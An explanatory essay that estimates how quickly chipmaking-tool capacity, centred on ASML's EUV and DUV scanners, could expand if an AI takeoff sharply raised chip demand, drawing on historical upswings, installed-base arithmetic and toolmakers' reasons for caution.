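# How quickly semiconductor toolmaking capacity could grow under takeoff demand

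## What is toolmaking capacity, and why would an AI takeoff depend on it?

Chipmakers produce computer chips in factories called fabs, which are essentially buildings full of very expensive machines. Chipmakers buy these machines from a small number of specialist companies. The industry calls the machines tools, the companies that build them toolmakers, and all the tools together wafer fab equipment. SEMI (2026), the equipment industry's trade association, put 2025 sales of wafer fab equipment at a record $116.9 billion.

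Toolmaking capacity is the largest number of chipmaking tools that toolmakers could produce in a year with their existing factories, staff and suppliers. It matters to an AI takeoff because AI runs on chips. If advanced AI increased demand for chips many times over, toolmakers would first have to supply many more tools, and there is a limit to how fast they can expand their output.

### What a fab buys

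A fab builds chips one layer at a time on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. ASML's *Strategic report* (2026), part of the Dutch toolmaker's annual report, describes the steps for a single layer. One tool deposits a film of material on the wafer, and another coats it with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography scanner then projects the circuit pattern onto the resist. After the resist is baked and developed, an etcher uses reactive gases to cut the pattern into the film. The fab also bombards some layers with ions to tune their electrical properties. It then strips off the remaining resist and begins the next layer. The whole process involves hundreds of steps and can take up to six months.

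Lithography determines how small the features on a chip can be, and shorter wavelengths of light print smaller features. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners print most layers of most chips, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners print the finest layers of the most advanced chips, including AI processors. ASML is the only company that makes EUV tools. In DUV, it competes mainly with Canon and Nikon of Japan.

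Other companies lead in the other steps. Elena Barbarini, who directs equipment research at the market-analysis firm Yole Group, names Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron as the leaders in deposition and etching, and KLA as the leader in the inspection and measurement tools that catch defects, in DQ India's *Who really controls chip supply?* Two Chinese toolmakers, Naura and AMEC, are growing quickly inside China's fabs.

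A fab needs all these tools in proportion. Ten more scanners don't help a chipmaker that is short of etchers, so toolmaking capacity is a set of capacities, and the scarcest one limits the rest. ASML is discussed more often than the other toolmakers because it has no rival in EUV and because it publishes the number of machines it sells as well as the revenue from them.

### From an order to a working tool

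A tool passes through three queues before it helps to make a chip.

In the first, the toolmaker waits for parts. ASML is largely an integrator. Outside suppliers account for about 80% of its bill of materials, and roughly 900 companies supply parts or modules for its products. Barbarini points out that the most precise subsystems (optics, light sources, vacuum modules and radio-frequency power supplies) each come from a small set of firms. Jacobs (2026) notes in *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year* that a single missing component can stall final assembly.

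The second queue is for assembly. An EUV tool takes months to assemble, and the work is done in cleanrooms because even a small particle of dust can disrupt it. The time from the start of assembly to shipping, called the cycle time, affects output as directly as floor space does. A factory with room for 30 tools at once ships 60 a year if the cycle time is six months, and 90 if it is four.

Installation is the third queue. The customer needs finished cleanroom space and enough electric power to run the tool, and the toolmaker controls neither. For some customers, ASML shortens the assembly queue but lengthens this one by shipping a tool early and doing part of the final testing, along with the formal acceptance, in the customer's fab.

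At any moment, the slowest of the three queues sets the pace for all of them. *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools* (Sterling, 2026) reports that JPMorgan analysts met ASML's finance chief in September 2026 and concluded that assembly speed, not the supply chain, was holding back EUV output. A month later ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors that its suppliers, including the optics maker Zeiss, were not the limiting factor. Both accounts rely on ASML's management, which has reasons to vouch for its suppliers, and both describe an expansion of about 30% a year. Nobody has tested whether the parts queue would stay short if ASML tried to double its output every year.

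Lead time runs from a customer's order to delivery, so unlike cycle time it includes the wait before assembly starts. In a boom, that wait can be far longer than the assembly. Sterling and Vifflin (2026), in *ASML will be unable to meet AI-driven customer demand in 2027, 2028*, report that some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and even 2030, for machines that take months to assemble. ASML (2026) reported a backlog of €38.8 billion at the end of 2025 and sales of €32.7 billion that year, which puts the queue at roughly 14 months of sales. A long lead time is therefore a sign that orders have exceeded capacity, not a good measure of how long a tool takes to build.

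### Takeoff and takeoff demand

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities rise very fast because AI has begun to speed up its own improvement. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops that could drive a takeoff. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods and other software improvements, which yield better AI. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips that existing fabs can make. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more fabs, which make more chips.

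The loops differ in how long each cycle takes. Forethought estimates that training a new model takes about three months. Fitting a new chip technology into existing fabs and printing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a new fab takes years. Only the chip-production loop needs new tools in large numbers, and Forethought expects AI to automate it last because it involves physical work of every kind.

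A takeoff could therefore begin without more toolmaking capacity. Forethought gives roughly even odds that the software loop could keep accelerating on the chips the world already has. Toolmaking matters if that loop stops accelerating early, or if the question is how much computing power the world has several years into the takeoff as well as how capable the best model is.

Even a takeoff driven by software alone would increase demand for chips, because each chip could do more useful work and would therefore be more valuable. Toolmakers would then face takeoff demand, in which buyers would pay almost any price to get more chips immediately.

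High prices cannot do much in the first months. Capacity is what it is, and a higher bid mostly decides which chipmaker gets the next scanner. A rich buyer can also go to the second-hand market. heise online's *Lithography systems* (2026) counts 27 refurbished machines among the 327 lithography systems that ASML sold in 2025. But a used tool that moves from one working fab to another adds nothing to the world's stock. (Refurbishment does add something when it brings an idle machine back to work.)

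The market of October 2026 is the closest yet to takeoff demand. Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reports that ASML's supply will fall short in both 2027 and 2028, and that the company now asks for sizeable down payments and expects to gain from price increases in both years. But the article also describes investors who doubt that AI spending will ever be recouped. Under actual takeoff demand, buyers would not have these doubts, but toolmakers still might.

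### Shipments, capacity, installed base and output per tool

When people say that ASML "has capacity" for a certain number of machines, they may mean any of four quantities, and one can rise while another falls.

Shipments are the tools that leave the factory in a year. ASML's *Financial performance* (2026) reports booked sales of 48 EUV systems and 279 DUV systems in 2025. Booked sales lag shipments slightly when the customer does the final acceptance, but over a few years the totals are about the same.

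A toolmaker's capacity is the most it could ship in a year. Shipments can fall well below capacity in a slump, and planned capacity can differ from what is actually built. In 2022 ASML planned to be able to make 90 EUV and 600 DUV systems a year by 2025–2026, according to Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand*. In 2026, when customers wanted every machine they could get, ASML expected to produce at least 60 EUV systems, which suggests that it had never built the capacity for all 90. So although ASML's 2025 sales were about half the planned figures, its EUV factories were probably running at more than half of their actual capacity.

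The installed base is all the tools already working in fabs. These tools make the chips, so a year's tool shipments affect chip output only by adding to the installed base.

The fourth quantity is output per installed tool. ASML's current mainstream EUV scanner handles 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than the previous model's 160. ASML also upgrades machines already in customers' fabs. Upgrading 300 of the older scanners to the newer speed would add as much printing capacity as 112 more of the old machines, without taking up more floor space.

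Upgrades have limits, though, because each one happens only once and the next has to wait for ASML's engineers to develop something faster. The rest of the factory also has to keep pace, according to Market Business News' *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (2026). New chip designs use up part of the gain too. According to the JPMorgan note, the use of EUV per chip is rising, so the same number of exposures yields fewer chips.

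### How fast the installed base can grow

The link between shipments and the installed base is simple bookkeeping. Call the base at the start of the year B, the year's shipments S, and the tools that fabs retire during the year R. The base at the end of the year is B + S − R, so

growth of the base = (S − R) / B.

For lithography, R is small. ASML says about 95% of the systems it has sold in the last 30 years are still in use, which implies that well under 1% of the base disappears each year. Many of those machines now belong to second owners who make simpler chips, so the stock that can serve the leading edge probably shrinks a little faster. Leaving out retirements simplifies the arithmetic and changes the result little.

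Consider an illustrative base of 300 tools and two toolmakers that each ship 65 tools in the first year. One then raises its shipments by about 30% a year, and the other doubles them every year.

| Year | Shipments, up about 30% a year | Base at year's end | Growth of base | Shipments, doubling | Base at year's end | Growth of base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 365 | 22% | 65 | 365 | 22% |
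| 2 | 85 | 450 | 23% | 130 | 495 | 36% |
| 3 | 110 | 560 | 24% | 260 | 755 | 53% |

The second toolmaker has quadrupled its shipments in two years, but the installed base grew by only about half in the third year. If shipments keep doubling each year, the base will grow by 69% in year four, 82% in year five and 90% in year six. The base grows more slowly than shipments because it takes years of larger shipments before newer machines make up most of it.

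The general rule takes one line to derive. Let r be this year's growth of the base and g the yearly growth of shipments. Next year the toolmaker ships S × (1 + g) tools into a base of B × (1 + r), so next year's growth of the base is

r × (1 + g) / (1 + r).

If shipments grow faster than the installed base (g is larger than r), the base grows faster next year than this year, and if g is smaller, it grows more slowly. r settles only when it equals g, so in the long run the installed base grows as fast as shipments do. If shipments stay at 65 a year, the same base of 300 grows by 22%, then 18%, then 15%, and the percentage drifts toward zero even though the fabs receive new machines every year. If fabs scrap a fixed share of their tools each year, the toolmaker has to ship more to sustain a given growth rate, but the long-run rate is still g.

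Faster tools also raise output. If the installed base of tools grows by 22% in a year and the average tool handles 10% more wafers, fabs can process about 34% more wafers (1.22 × 1.10). A takeoff could get a good deal of extra output this way at the start, but speed gains could permanently replace growth in tool shipments only if they continued every year. Otherwise, chip supply can keep doubling only if shipments keep doubling, and since shipments cannot exceed toolmaking capacity, that capacity has to double too.

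Stating growth rates as doubling times helps because writers on takeoff usually think in doublings, while the industry reports percentages. A quantity that grows at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 years | 24 years |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 12.6 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 8.8 years |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 5.7 years |
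| 100% | 1 year | 3.3 years |
| 300% | 6 months | 1.7 years |

These conversions work for sales as well as for tools, but the two can grow at very different rates. SEMI forecasts that sales of wafer fab equipment will grow by 23.1% in 2026, a pace that would double them in about 3.3 years, but part of that growth may come from more expensive tools rather than more of them. In 2025, ASML's sales rose by 15.6% while the number of lithography systems it sold fell from 418 to 327, because customers bought fewer of the cheaper machines and more of the expensive ones.

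## How fast has tool output grown in past demand surges?

Demand for chipmaking tools has surged five times since the late 1990s: in 1999–2000, 2009–2010, 2016–2018, 2020–2022, and from 2024. Toolmakers had a strong incentive to ship as much as they could in those years, so their growth is a fair guide to how fast they can expand when customers are waiting.

The record is hard to interpret, though, because most of the figures give monetary value rather than the number of machines. Some of the biggest jumps also came right after a slump, when toolmakers only had to restart existing production lines.

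### The industry's five upswings

SEMI publishes the industry's billings, the amounts toolmakers invoice their customers. The yearly totals include test and packaging equipment, so they are larger than sales of wafer fab equipment alone. SEMI does not adjust them for inflation.

Billings for 2026 are available only for the first three quarters. SEMI (2026) reported $40.5 billion for the second quarter, 11% above the first, and later reported $48.8 billion for the third. The nine-month total is about $126 billion. The full-year figure in the table below is about $175 billion, based on the assumption that the fourth quarter only matches the third.

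| Upswing | From | To | Growth per year | Growth per year since the previous peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | $25.5bn (1999) | $47.7bn (2000) | 87% | – |
| 2009–2010 | $15.9bn (2009) | $39.5bn (2010) | 148% | −3% (from $42.8bn in 2007) |
| 2016–2018 | $36.5bn (2015) | $64.5bn (2018) | 21% | 6% (from $43.5bn in 2011) |
| 2020–2022 | $59.8bn (2019) | $107.6bn (2022) | 22% | 14% (from $64.5bn in 2018) |
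| 2024–2026 | $106.3bn (2023) | about $175bn (2026) | 18% | 13% (from $107.6bn in 2022) |

The 148% growth in billings in 2010 is the largest in the table but probably the least informative about how fast toolmakers can add capacity. Billings had fallen by nearly two-thirds between 2007 and 2009, but the factories, designs and most of the suppliers remained. Toolmakers were therefore restarting idle lines, which is much easier than building new ones, and they still billed less in 2010 than in 2007.

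I think 2000 is the best historical evidence that tool output can quickly jump beyond its old peak. Part of the 87% growth was also a rebound, from a slump in 1998. But 2000 ended far above any earlier year, and toolmakers can't have done that with idle lines alone. Applied Materials, then the largest toolmaker, nearly doubled its revenue in its 2000 fiscal year, from about $5 billion to $9.6 billion. The industry was less than a third of its present size, though, and its machines were simpler (no toolmaker was yet selling an EUV scanner). Expanding that fast could also prove expensive, since the industry didn't beat its 2000 total until 2017.

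Measuring from one peak to the next removes the effect of the rebound, and on that basis billings grew 13% to 14% a year in each of the last two upswings, fast enough to double every five to six years. But this growth rate reflects weak demand in the slump years between peaks as well as limited supply, so it understates how fast toolmakers could grow if demand stayed strong.

A better test is how fast output grows after passing its old peak, while customers are still waiting for tools. Billings set a record of $71.2 billion in 2020, then rose by 44% in 2021 and 5% in 2022, or about 23% a year over the two years. The 2021 increase alone doesn't establish a rate, since growth slowed sharply the next year even though demand remained. Lithography tools, at least, were in severe shortage in 2022.

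The 2021 surge was broad across the big toolmakers. In the fiscal year that best captures it, their accounts show revenue growth of 46% at Lam Research, 43% at Tokyo Electron, 34% at Applied Materials and 33% at KLA, though the comparison is loose because their fiscal years end in different months. Lam grew fastest over a longer period, with revenue rising from $5.3 billion in fiscal 2015 to $11.1 billion in fiscal 2018, or 28% a year, and this was not a rebound from a slump. Memory makers were switching to flash chips built as tall stacks of layers, which need far more etching, and etchers are Lam's main business.

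### More machines, or more expensive ones?

A toolmaker's revenue can grow because it sells more machines, raises its prices, or shifts its sales toward costlier models. ASML publishes machine counts, which make it possible to separate the first cause from the other two.

| Period | ASML's sales | Growth per year | Lithography systems sold | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2010 | €1.60bn to €4.51bn | 182% | 70 to 197 | 181% |
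| 2016 to 2018 | €6.79bn to €10.94bn | 27% | 157 to 224 | 19% |
| 2019 to 2022 | €11.82bn to €21.17bn | 21% | 229 to 345 | 15% |
| 2024 to 2025 | €28.26bn to €32.67bn | 16% | 418 to 327 | −22% |

ASML's revenue and the number of machines it sold grew in step in 2010, but not over the longer period since 2007, the last good year before the financial crisis. ASML sold 260 machines in 2007 and only 197 in 2010, yet its revenue was nearly a fifth higher in 2010. It was selling more immersion scanners, the DUV machines that project light through a thin film of water to print finer detail, and these cost much more than the older "dry" kind.

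The same thing happened more sharply in 2025. ASML's EUV revenue rose by 39%, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, but the number of EUV machines sold rose by only 9%, from 44 to 48. Average revenue per machine therefore rose by about 27% (1.39 / 1.09). Most of the standard EUV tools ASML sold that year were the newer, faster model, for which it charged more.

Some sources give 44 as the number of EUV tools ASML sold in 2025, and others give 48. ASML booked sales of 44 low-NA machines, the standard kind, and 4 high-NA machines, which print finer patterns and cost about twice as much. The total for 2024 was also 44, made up of 42 low-NA machines and 2 high-NA ones. ASML plans about 65 low-NA machines for 2026, which is 48% more than the 44 in 2025. Comparing 65 with the combined total of 48 would understate the growth as 35%.

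ASML's total machine sales fell by a fifth that year, entirely because DUV sales dropped from 374 machines to 279. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* gives 129 immersion tools in 2024 and 131 in 2025, so the drop was in the simpler DUV machines, which fell from 245 to 148. The total alone is therefore a misleading measure of how ASML's output changed during the AI boom.

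Whether machine count or revenue is the better measure depends on the question. The count of comparable machines is the better guide to how much work a toolmaker's factories, staff and suppliers can do. When estimating how many chips the world can make, some of the price increase should count as real output, because the newer machine prints more wafers an hour. On an earlier ASML call, the company expected customers to add about 30% more EUV capacity in 2025 than in 2024 with about the same number of machines (Equibles, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). Revenue growth that year was closer to the growth in printing capacity than growth in the machine count was.

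Revenue from other toolmakers needs the same caution, but it is harder to correct. Applied Materials, Lam, Tokyo Electron and KLA sell many kinds of tools at very different prices and don't publish yearly machine counts comparable to ASML's. I would therefore treat their revenue growth as an upper bound on growth in the number of tools they built, at least in years when prices were rising.

### The shortage of 2021 and 2022

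Before the present boom, the closest thing to an experiment with unlimited demand came during the pandemic. People bought more electronics, carmakers ran out of chips, and every large chipmaker decided to expand at the same time. At the peak, ASML could meet only about half of the demand for its machines (van Gerven 2026, *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*).

In spring 2022 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, warned of shortages for the next two years. He said ASML would ship more machines each year, but not enough, and that it needed to raise its capacity by significantly more than 50%, which would take time.

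Here is what ASML sold in those years.

| Year | All lithography systems | Growth | of which EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 258 | – | 31 |
| 2021 | 309 | 20% | 42 |
| 2022 | 345 | 12% | 40 |
| 2023 | 449 | 30% | 53 |

When customers were asking for about twice what ASML could make, the company took three years to increase its output by 74%, or about 20% a year. The number of EUV machines dipped in 2022, partly because ASML could not record some of the machines it shipped early as sales until the following year. ASML averaged about 46 EUV machines a year across 2022 and 2023, only slightly more than in 2021.

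"Half of demand" is a loose figure, and chipmakers in a shortage tend to ask for more machines than they need, so real demand was probably lower. ASML also had reason to be careful because it didn't know how long the boom would last. A toolmaker certain of ten years of demand might have moved faster. Still, under heavy pressure, the number of machines grew by 12% to 30% a year, with the fastest growth in the last year, after the expansion had had time to take effect. Part of the larger expansion that ASML announced in 2022 was still in reserve four years later. Van Gerven describes it as capacity that ASML could activate when needed, and says that the ramp-up was in full swing in April 2026.

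### ASML's plans for 2026 to 2028

At the start of 2026, ASML forecast sales of €34–39 billion for the year, 4–19% more than in 2025. It raised the forecast to €36–40 billion in the spring, €43–45 billion in July and €44–45 billion in October. The October forecast is about 36% above 2025 sales.

In April, ASML planned to make at least 60 low-NA EUV systems in 2026 and to be able to make at least 80 in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). By July the 2026 figure was about 65. Between April and July, ASML therefore raised its planned EUV output by perhaps 8%, while it raised the midpoint of its sales forecast by 16%. Part of the difference came from customers paying for upgrades to machines they already owned. In a video interview with its two top executives, ASML (2026) expected service and upgrade revenue to grow by more than 30% in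 2026 and said many of the upgrades were software, which customers can install without stopping a machine for long.

In July ASML (2026) also said it planned to add 30% to its capacity for both low-NA EUV and immersion DUV for 2027, and that it was investigating another 30% for both in 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* (2026) converts these percentages into numbers of machines.

| | 2025 (sold) | 2026 (expected) | 2027 (planned) | 2028 (under investigation in July) |
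|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-NA EUV | 44 | about 65 | about 85 | about 110 |
| Immersion DUV | 131 | about 130 | about 170 | about 220 |

ASML expected its EUV revenue to grow by about 45% in 2026 and its count of low-NA machines by about 48%, so nearly all of the growth comes from selling more machines, unlike in 2025. The 48% is slightly inexact because it compares 65 expected shipments in 2026 with 44 booked sales in 2025. Immersion is flat in 2026 at about 130 machines, and Fouquet said the company had to "reaccelerate" its output to ship even that many.

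Here too, part of the 48% increase from 2025 to 2026 is a rebound. ASML sold 53 EUV machines in 2023, all of them low-NA, then 42 low-NA machines in 2024 and 44 in 2025. The 65 machines of 2026 are 23% more than in 2023, which is growth of about 7% a year. Growth is faster if we account for machine speed. If every machine printed 160 wafers an hour in 2023 and 220 in 2026, the printing capacity that ASML ships in a year has grown by about 19% annually.

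Output also picked up during the year. Sales in the first half of 2026 were 17% higher than a year earlier, according to ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2026* (2026). To reach the October forecast, sales in the second half would have to be 50% to 56% higher than in the second half of 2025. ASML sold 79 machines in the first quarter, 91 in the second and 121 in the third, a rise of more than half in six months. But quarterly counts vary a lot, and ASML averaged 112 machines a quarter in 2023.

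ASML's July plan was meant to ease fears of an equipment bottleneck, and for a while it did. Sterling and Vifflin (2026), in *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*, quote analysts who had seen ASML as the limit on the whole equipment industry and now thought the limit was easing. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said the plan already allowed for Terafab, the chip factory Elon Musk is building in Texas. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, said the same month that it did not expect equipment shortages to constrain its expansion.

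On 14 October, however, ASML (2026) announced that its supply "as currently planned for both 2027 and 2028 will not fully meet" customers' demand, and that it was looking for ways to increase supply by more than 30% in 2028. Six months earlier, Fouquet had told shareholders that ASML would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means". The extra amount under discussion is small. Khaleej Times puts it at perhaps a dozen EUV machines on top of the 110 planned, which would make growth in 2028 about 44% instead of 30%.

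I think ASML's planned 30% growth is weaker evidence of the most it could do than it seems. ASML chose the figure in July to match the demand it could see, and when that demand grew it started looking for ways to make more, so 30% is not a physical ceiling. But its options for 2028 were already narrow. The plan relies on making better use of the buildings ASML already has, with no new cleanroom space, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Jacob (2026), in *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*, reports that ASML is trying to shorten its cycle time and that the first phase of its new campus will not be finished until 2029. ASML had a year's sales in its backlog, customers paying deposits and a rising share price, yet it was seeking only about a dozen more machines two years out, which strongly suggests that money was not the main constraint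 by then.

### The rest of the industry in 2026

ASML is not typical of toolmakers, but the others are also growing quickly. SEMI reported that global billings for chipmaking tools in the third quarter of 2026 were 45% higher than a year earlier, up from 23% growth in the second quarter. ASML's new and used machines account for roughly a fifth of the third-quarter total, so its growth alone could not explain the increase. Billings rose by 21% in a single quarter. At that rate they would more than double in a year, but we should not expect that, because one quarter's billings can include price increases and deliveries delayed from the previous quarter.

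Forecasters don't expect it either. SMM's *global 300mm fab equipment spending to reach 227 billion USD by 2029* reports SEMI's forecast that equipment spending at fabs using 300 mm wafers, the largest size in production, will rise by 31% to $149 billion in 2026. SEMI expects it to reach $227 billion in 2029, which is growth of about 15% a year after 2026. Morningstar's analysts expect a similar slowdown at ASML, with sales growing 28% a year from 2026 to 2028 and then by high single digits. These forecasts reflect demand as much as supply and come from people who expect the boom to cool, so they don't show how fast toolmakers could grow if it continued.

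### The fastest growth on record

The table gives the fastest growth I found for each measure, separating rebounds from growth that began without a slump immediately before it.

| | Out of a slump | With no slump just before |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, one year | 182% (ASML, 2010) | 46% (Lam, fiscal 2021) |
| Machines, one year | 181% (ASML, 2010) | 30% (ASML, 2023) |
| Revenue, three years | 44% a year (ASML, 2009–2012) | 28% a year (Lam, fiscal 2015–2018) |
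| Machines, three years | 34% a year (ASML, 2009–2012) | 20% a year (ASML, 2020–2023) |

The industry's 87% in 2000 belongs somewhere between the two columns. I also left out the early years of EUV, when ASML's sales went from 18 machines in 2018 to 42 in 2021, or 33% a year. EUV was a new product starting from almost nothing, and a toolmaker can grow a small line quickly by moving people and floor space from its larger ones, but it can't grow all its lines that way at once.

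ASML's current plan would mean faster growth than the right-hand column shows. Its output would grow 36% a year, from 44 low-NA machines in 2025 to 110 in 2028, or 40% a year if it can make the extra dozen. Measured from the 53 machines of 2023, growth to 2028 would average about 16% a year.

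## Why do toolmakers hesitate to build capacity ahead of demand?

Toolmakers hesitate to build capacity ahead of demand because even a mild slowdown in the chip industry can cost them a large part of their sales, and they have been through several. They have often waited for firm orders before expanding, although new capacity takes years to build and waiting makes them late for every surge. ASML gained the confidence to expand in 2026 once customers began to back their orders with down payments, according to Morningstar.

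### Why tool sales swing more than chip sales

Fabs buy tools either to expand or to replace old machines. Suppose the world's fabs expand capacity by 20% in a year and replace 5% of their existing tools. They buy tools equal to 25% of their starting capacity. The next year, chip demand is still rising, but only half as fast.

| Year | Capacity at start | Expansion | Replacement | Tools bought | Change in tool sales |
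|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fabs grow by 20% | 100 | 20 | 5 | 25 | – |
| 2: fabs grow by 10% | 120 | 12 | 6 | 18 | −28% |
| 3: fabs stop growing | 132 | 0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | −63% |

Chip output doesn't fall in any of these years, yet tool sales drop by nearly three-quarters. If the fabs had kept growing at 20%, they would have bought 30 units in year 2. A toolmaker that had built enough capacity to supply those 30 units would have 40% of it idle.

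Economists call this the accelerator effect. Demand for machines depends mostly on how fast output is growing, and only a little on how large it already is. If fabs grow at a rate g and replace a share d of their tools, they buy (g + d) × capacity, so the smaller d is, the more sharply tool sales swing when growth changes. Fabs retire well under 1% of their lithography machines each year. With d at 1%, tool sales in the example would fall from 21 to 13 to 1.3.

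If new orders fall, toolmakers still earn money from servicing, upgrading and supplying spare parts for the machines they have already sold. This business brought in €2.8 billion of ASML's €9.3 billion of sales in the second quarter of 2026 (ASML, 2026).

### The record of slumps

| Slump | Industry billings before | At the low | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2002 | $47.7bn (2000) | about $20bn (2002) | nearly 60% |
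| 2008–2009 | $42.8bn (2007) | $15.9bn (2009) | 63% |
| 2019 | $64.5bn (2018) | $59.8bn (2019) | 7% |
| 2023 | $107.6bn (2022) | $106.3bn (2023) | 1% |

After the internet boom ended, Applied Materials' annual revenue fell from $9.6 billion in fiscal 2000 to about $4.5 billion in fiscal 2003, and it laid off workers in several rounds. During the financial crisis, ASML's sales fell from 260 machines in 2007 to 70 in 2009. ASML cut about 1,000 jobs at the end of 2008, and Applied cut about 1,800.

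The last two slumps look trivial by comparison, but the industry total combines customers whose spending can move very differently. In 2023, Chinese fabs were buying heavily while memory makers elsewhere had nearly stopped buying. Lam Research depends on memory makers more than its rivals do. Its quarterly revenue fell 39% between the end of 2022 and the middle of 2023, and it cut about 1,300 jobs.

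Layoffs also cost money later, because the toolmaker has to train new people when demand returns. The other danger is unsold stock. Toolmakers buy parts months ahead in a boom, and if the orders vanish they may have to write off parts that their next model can't use. Lam held $4.6 billion of inventory in September 2026, equal to more than half of that quarter's revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *LRCX Stock Tumbles Overnight Despite Record Profits*.

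Toolmakers haven't been good at predicting slumps. Patel (2022), in *Can You Trust Semiconductor Capital Equipment Firms?*, recalls that they were all extremely bullish in 2018, just before chipmakers slowed their spending, and that shares in Applied and Lam then fell by more than 40%. Some of these shares had again fallen that far when he was writing in June 2022. Investors were too gloomy that time, at least about the industry as a whole, since billings fell by only 1% in 2023.

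The accelerator effect is strongest after fast growth, and billings are again growing very fast, so the two mild slumps are not good evidence that the cycle has become permanently milder.

### When an extra slot is worth building

Call the floor space, test equipment and crew needed to build one more machine a year a production slot. Let U be the profit if the slot is used, C the cost if it stands idle, and p the chance that it is used. The toolmaker expects to gain p × U and to lose (1 − p) × C, so the slot is worth building if

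p > C / (C + U).

Operations researchers know this as the newsvendor rule, after a seller who must decide each morning how many papers to stock.

Take a toolmaker that earns 100 on a used slot and loses 20 on an idle one. It should build if the chance of use is above 20 / 120, or 1 in 6. A parts supplier that earns 2 and risks 2 needs better than 2 / 4, or 1 in 2. Both companies may hold exactly the same view of the future, say a 40% chance that the boom lasts, and the toolmaker will expand while its supplier won't. (The numbers are illustrative.)

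A slot lasts for years, so p can also stand for the share of that time it is in use. If a slot lasts ten years, the toolmaker needs it to be in use for a little under two years, and the supplier for more than five.

ASML's published figures can be used to test the rule. *Megatrends, wafer demand and capacity plans to support future growth* (Wennink, 2022) put the company's extra investment in capacity at about €0.5 billion a year for five years, which would add about €0.2 billion a year in depreciation. An EUV machine sells for about $200 million and ASML's gross margin is about 54%, so the gross profit on two machines a year would cover that depreciation. ASML planned to add nearly 60 EUV machines a year to the 31 it sold in 2020, as well as several hundred DUV machines. Counting only the EUV machines and only the depreciation, ASML should have built the whole expansion under the rule if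 it saw at least a 1 in 30 chance of using it.

Buildings and equipment therefore can't explain ASML's caution. Staff and parts cost far more, and staff must be paid every month even when idle. ASML's suppliers would also have to expand, and Wennink expected them to invest about €2 billion. ASML itself had the cash to expand. In the same week, ASML (2022) announced a plan to buy back up to €12 billion of its own shares, almost five times what it intended to spend on the expansion.

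The profit from an extra slot may also be smaller than it looks. A customer that can't get an EUV scanner this year has no other supplier, so it will often wait and buy one next year. Suppose four in five customers would wait. The extra slot then adds only 20 of profit instead of 100, and the threshold rises from 1 in 6 to 1 in 2. Lam and Tokyo Electron, by contrast, compete for etch orders, so either can permanently lose a customer that won't wait. If this is right, ASML has the least reason to build early because it has the strongest monopoly, although its managers say they want to avoid becoming the bottleneck.

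### ASML's 2022 plan and the slump that followed

ASML made its boldest recent bet just after the pandemic shortage, when it planned for 90 low-NA EUV and 600 DUV machines a year by 2025–2026 and 20 high-NA machines a year by 2027–2028. These targets went beyond a plan it had made only a year earlier. Bits&Chips' *ASML hints at 60 billion euros in sales by 2030* reports that the company also raised its 2025 sales forecast at the time, from €24–30 billion to €30–40 billion.

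ASML's capacity plan relied on long-range forecasts. Wennink expected the world's wafer capacity to grow by about 6.5% a year until 2030, and up to 0.8 percentage points faster if governments insisted on domestic fabs and chipmakers overbuilt to win market share. He cited analysts who expected a chip market of $1.0–1.3 trillion in 2030. By September 2026, McKinsey's forecast for 2030 was $2.3 trillion. ASML also expected a slump at some point. In his slides, Wennink described the figures as "capacity plans, not shipment plans" and said ASML would keep the flexibility to "adjust in down-cycle".

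ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024, down from 53 the year before. That July its managers still expected 2025 to be "a strong year", but in the autumn they cut the top of their 2025 sales forecast from €40 billion to €35 billion. Bits&Chips reported that Intel and Samsung were both in trouble and postponing orders.

A year later the managers made the opposite mistake and were too cautious. In July 2025 Fouquet said of growth in 2026 that "we can't confirm it at this stage", according to Bits&Chips' *ASML remains cautious about 2026*. RTÉ reported that by the end of the year, ASML's bookings had jumped from €5.4 billion in one quarter to €13.2 billion in the next.

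ASML seems to have slowed the 2022 expansion without abandoning it. Van Gerven describes capacity that the company could activate when needed, which fits a toolmaker that kept preparing space but held back on crews and parts. In April 2026, ASML was setting aside €2 billion for infrastructure and equipment, according to ITdaily's *ASML aims to produce 60 EUV machines in 2026* (2026). It expects to ship about 65 low-NA machines in 2026, the last year of the original window, and does not plan to pass 90 until 2028.

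A cautious manager would say ASML was right to wait. It sold 44 low-NA machines in 2025, so if it had finished its planned capacity for 90 a year on time, more than half would have been idle. Customers who couldn't get enough machines in 2022 were postponing orders in 2024.

Expanding early looks better once 2026 is counted. With capacity for 90 EUV machines a year, ASML could have shipped 25 more in 2026, worth about $2.7 billion in gross profit at today's price and margin. Depreciation on the whole expansion over two idle years would have been less than $0.5 billion. Expanding early would therefore have lost money only if keeping crews and parts ready through 2024 and 2025 had cost more than about $2 billion.

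That estimate favors the case for building early, because it assumes buyers for all 25 machines. In July 2026 Fouquet said that higher output had allowed ASML to meet its customers' requests for additional systems that year. Some of the extra production slots might therefore have stayed empty until 2027, when ASML expects to fall short of demand.

The cost of being late depends on how long the boom lasts. If it runs into the 2030s, most customers who can't get tools in 2027 will buy them later, and ASML will lose little except time. If it ends in 2028, ASML will lose those sales. A short boom is therefore the worst case both for a toolmaker that waited and for one that is only now starting to build.

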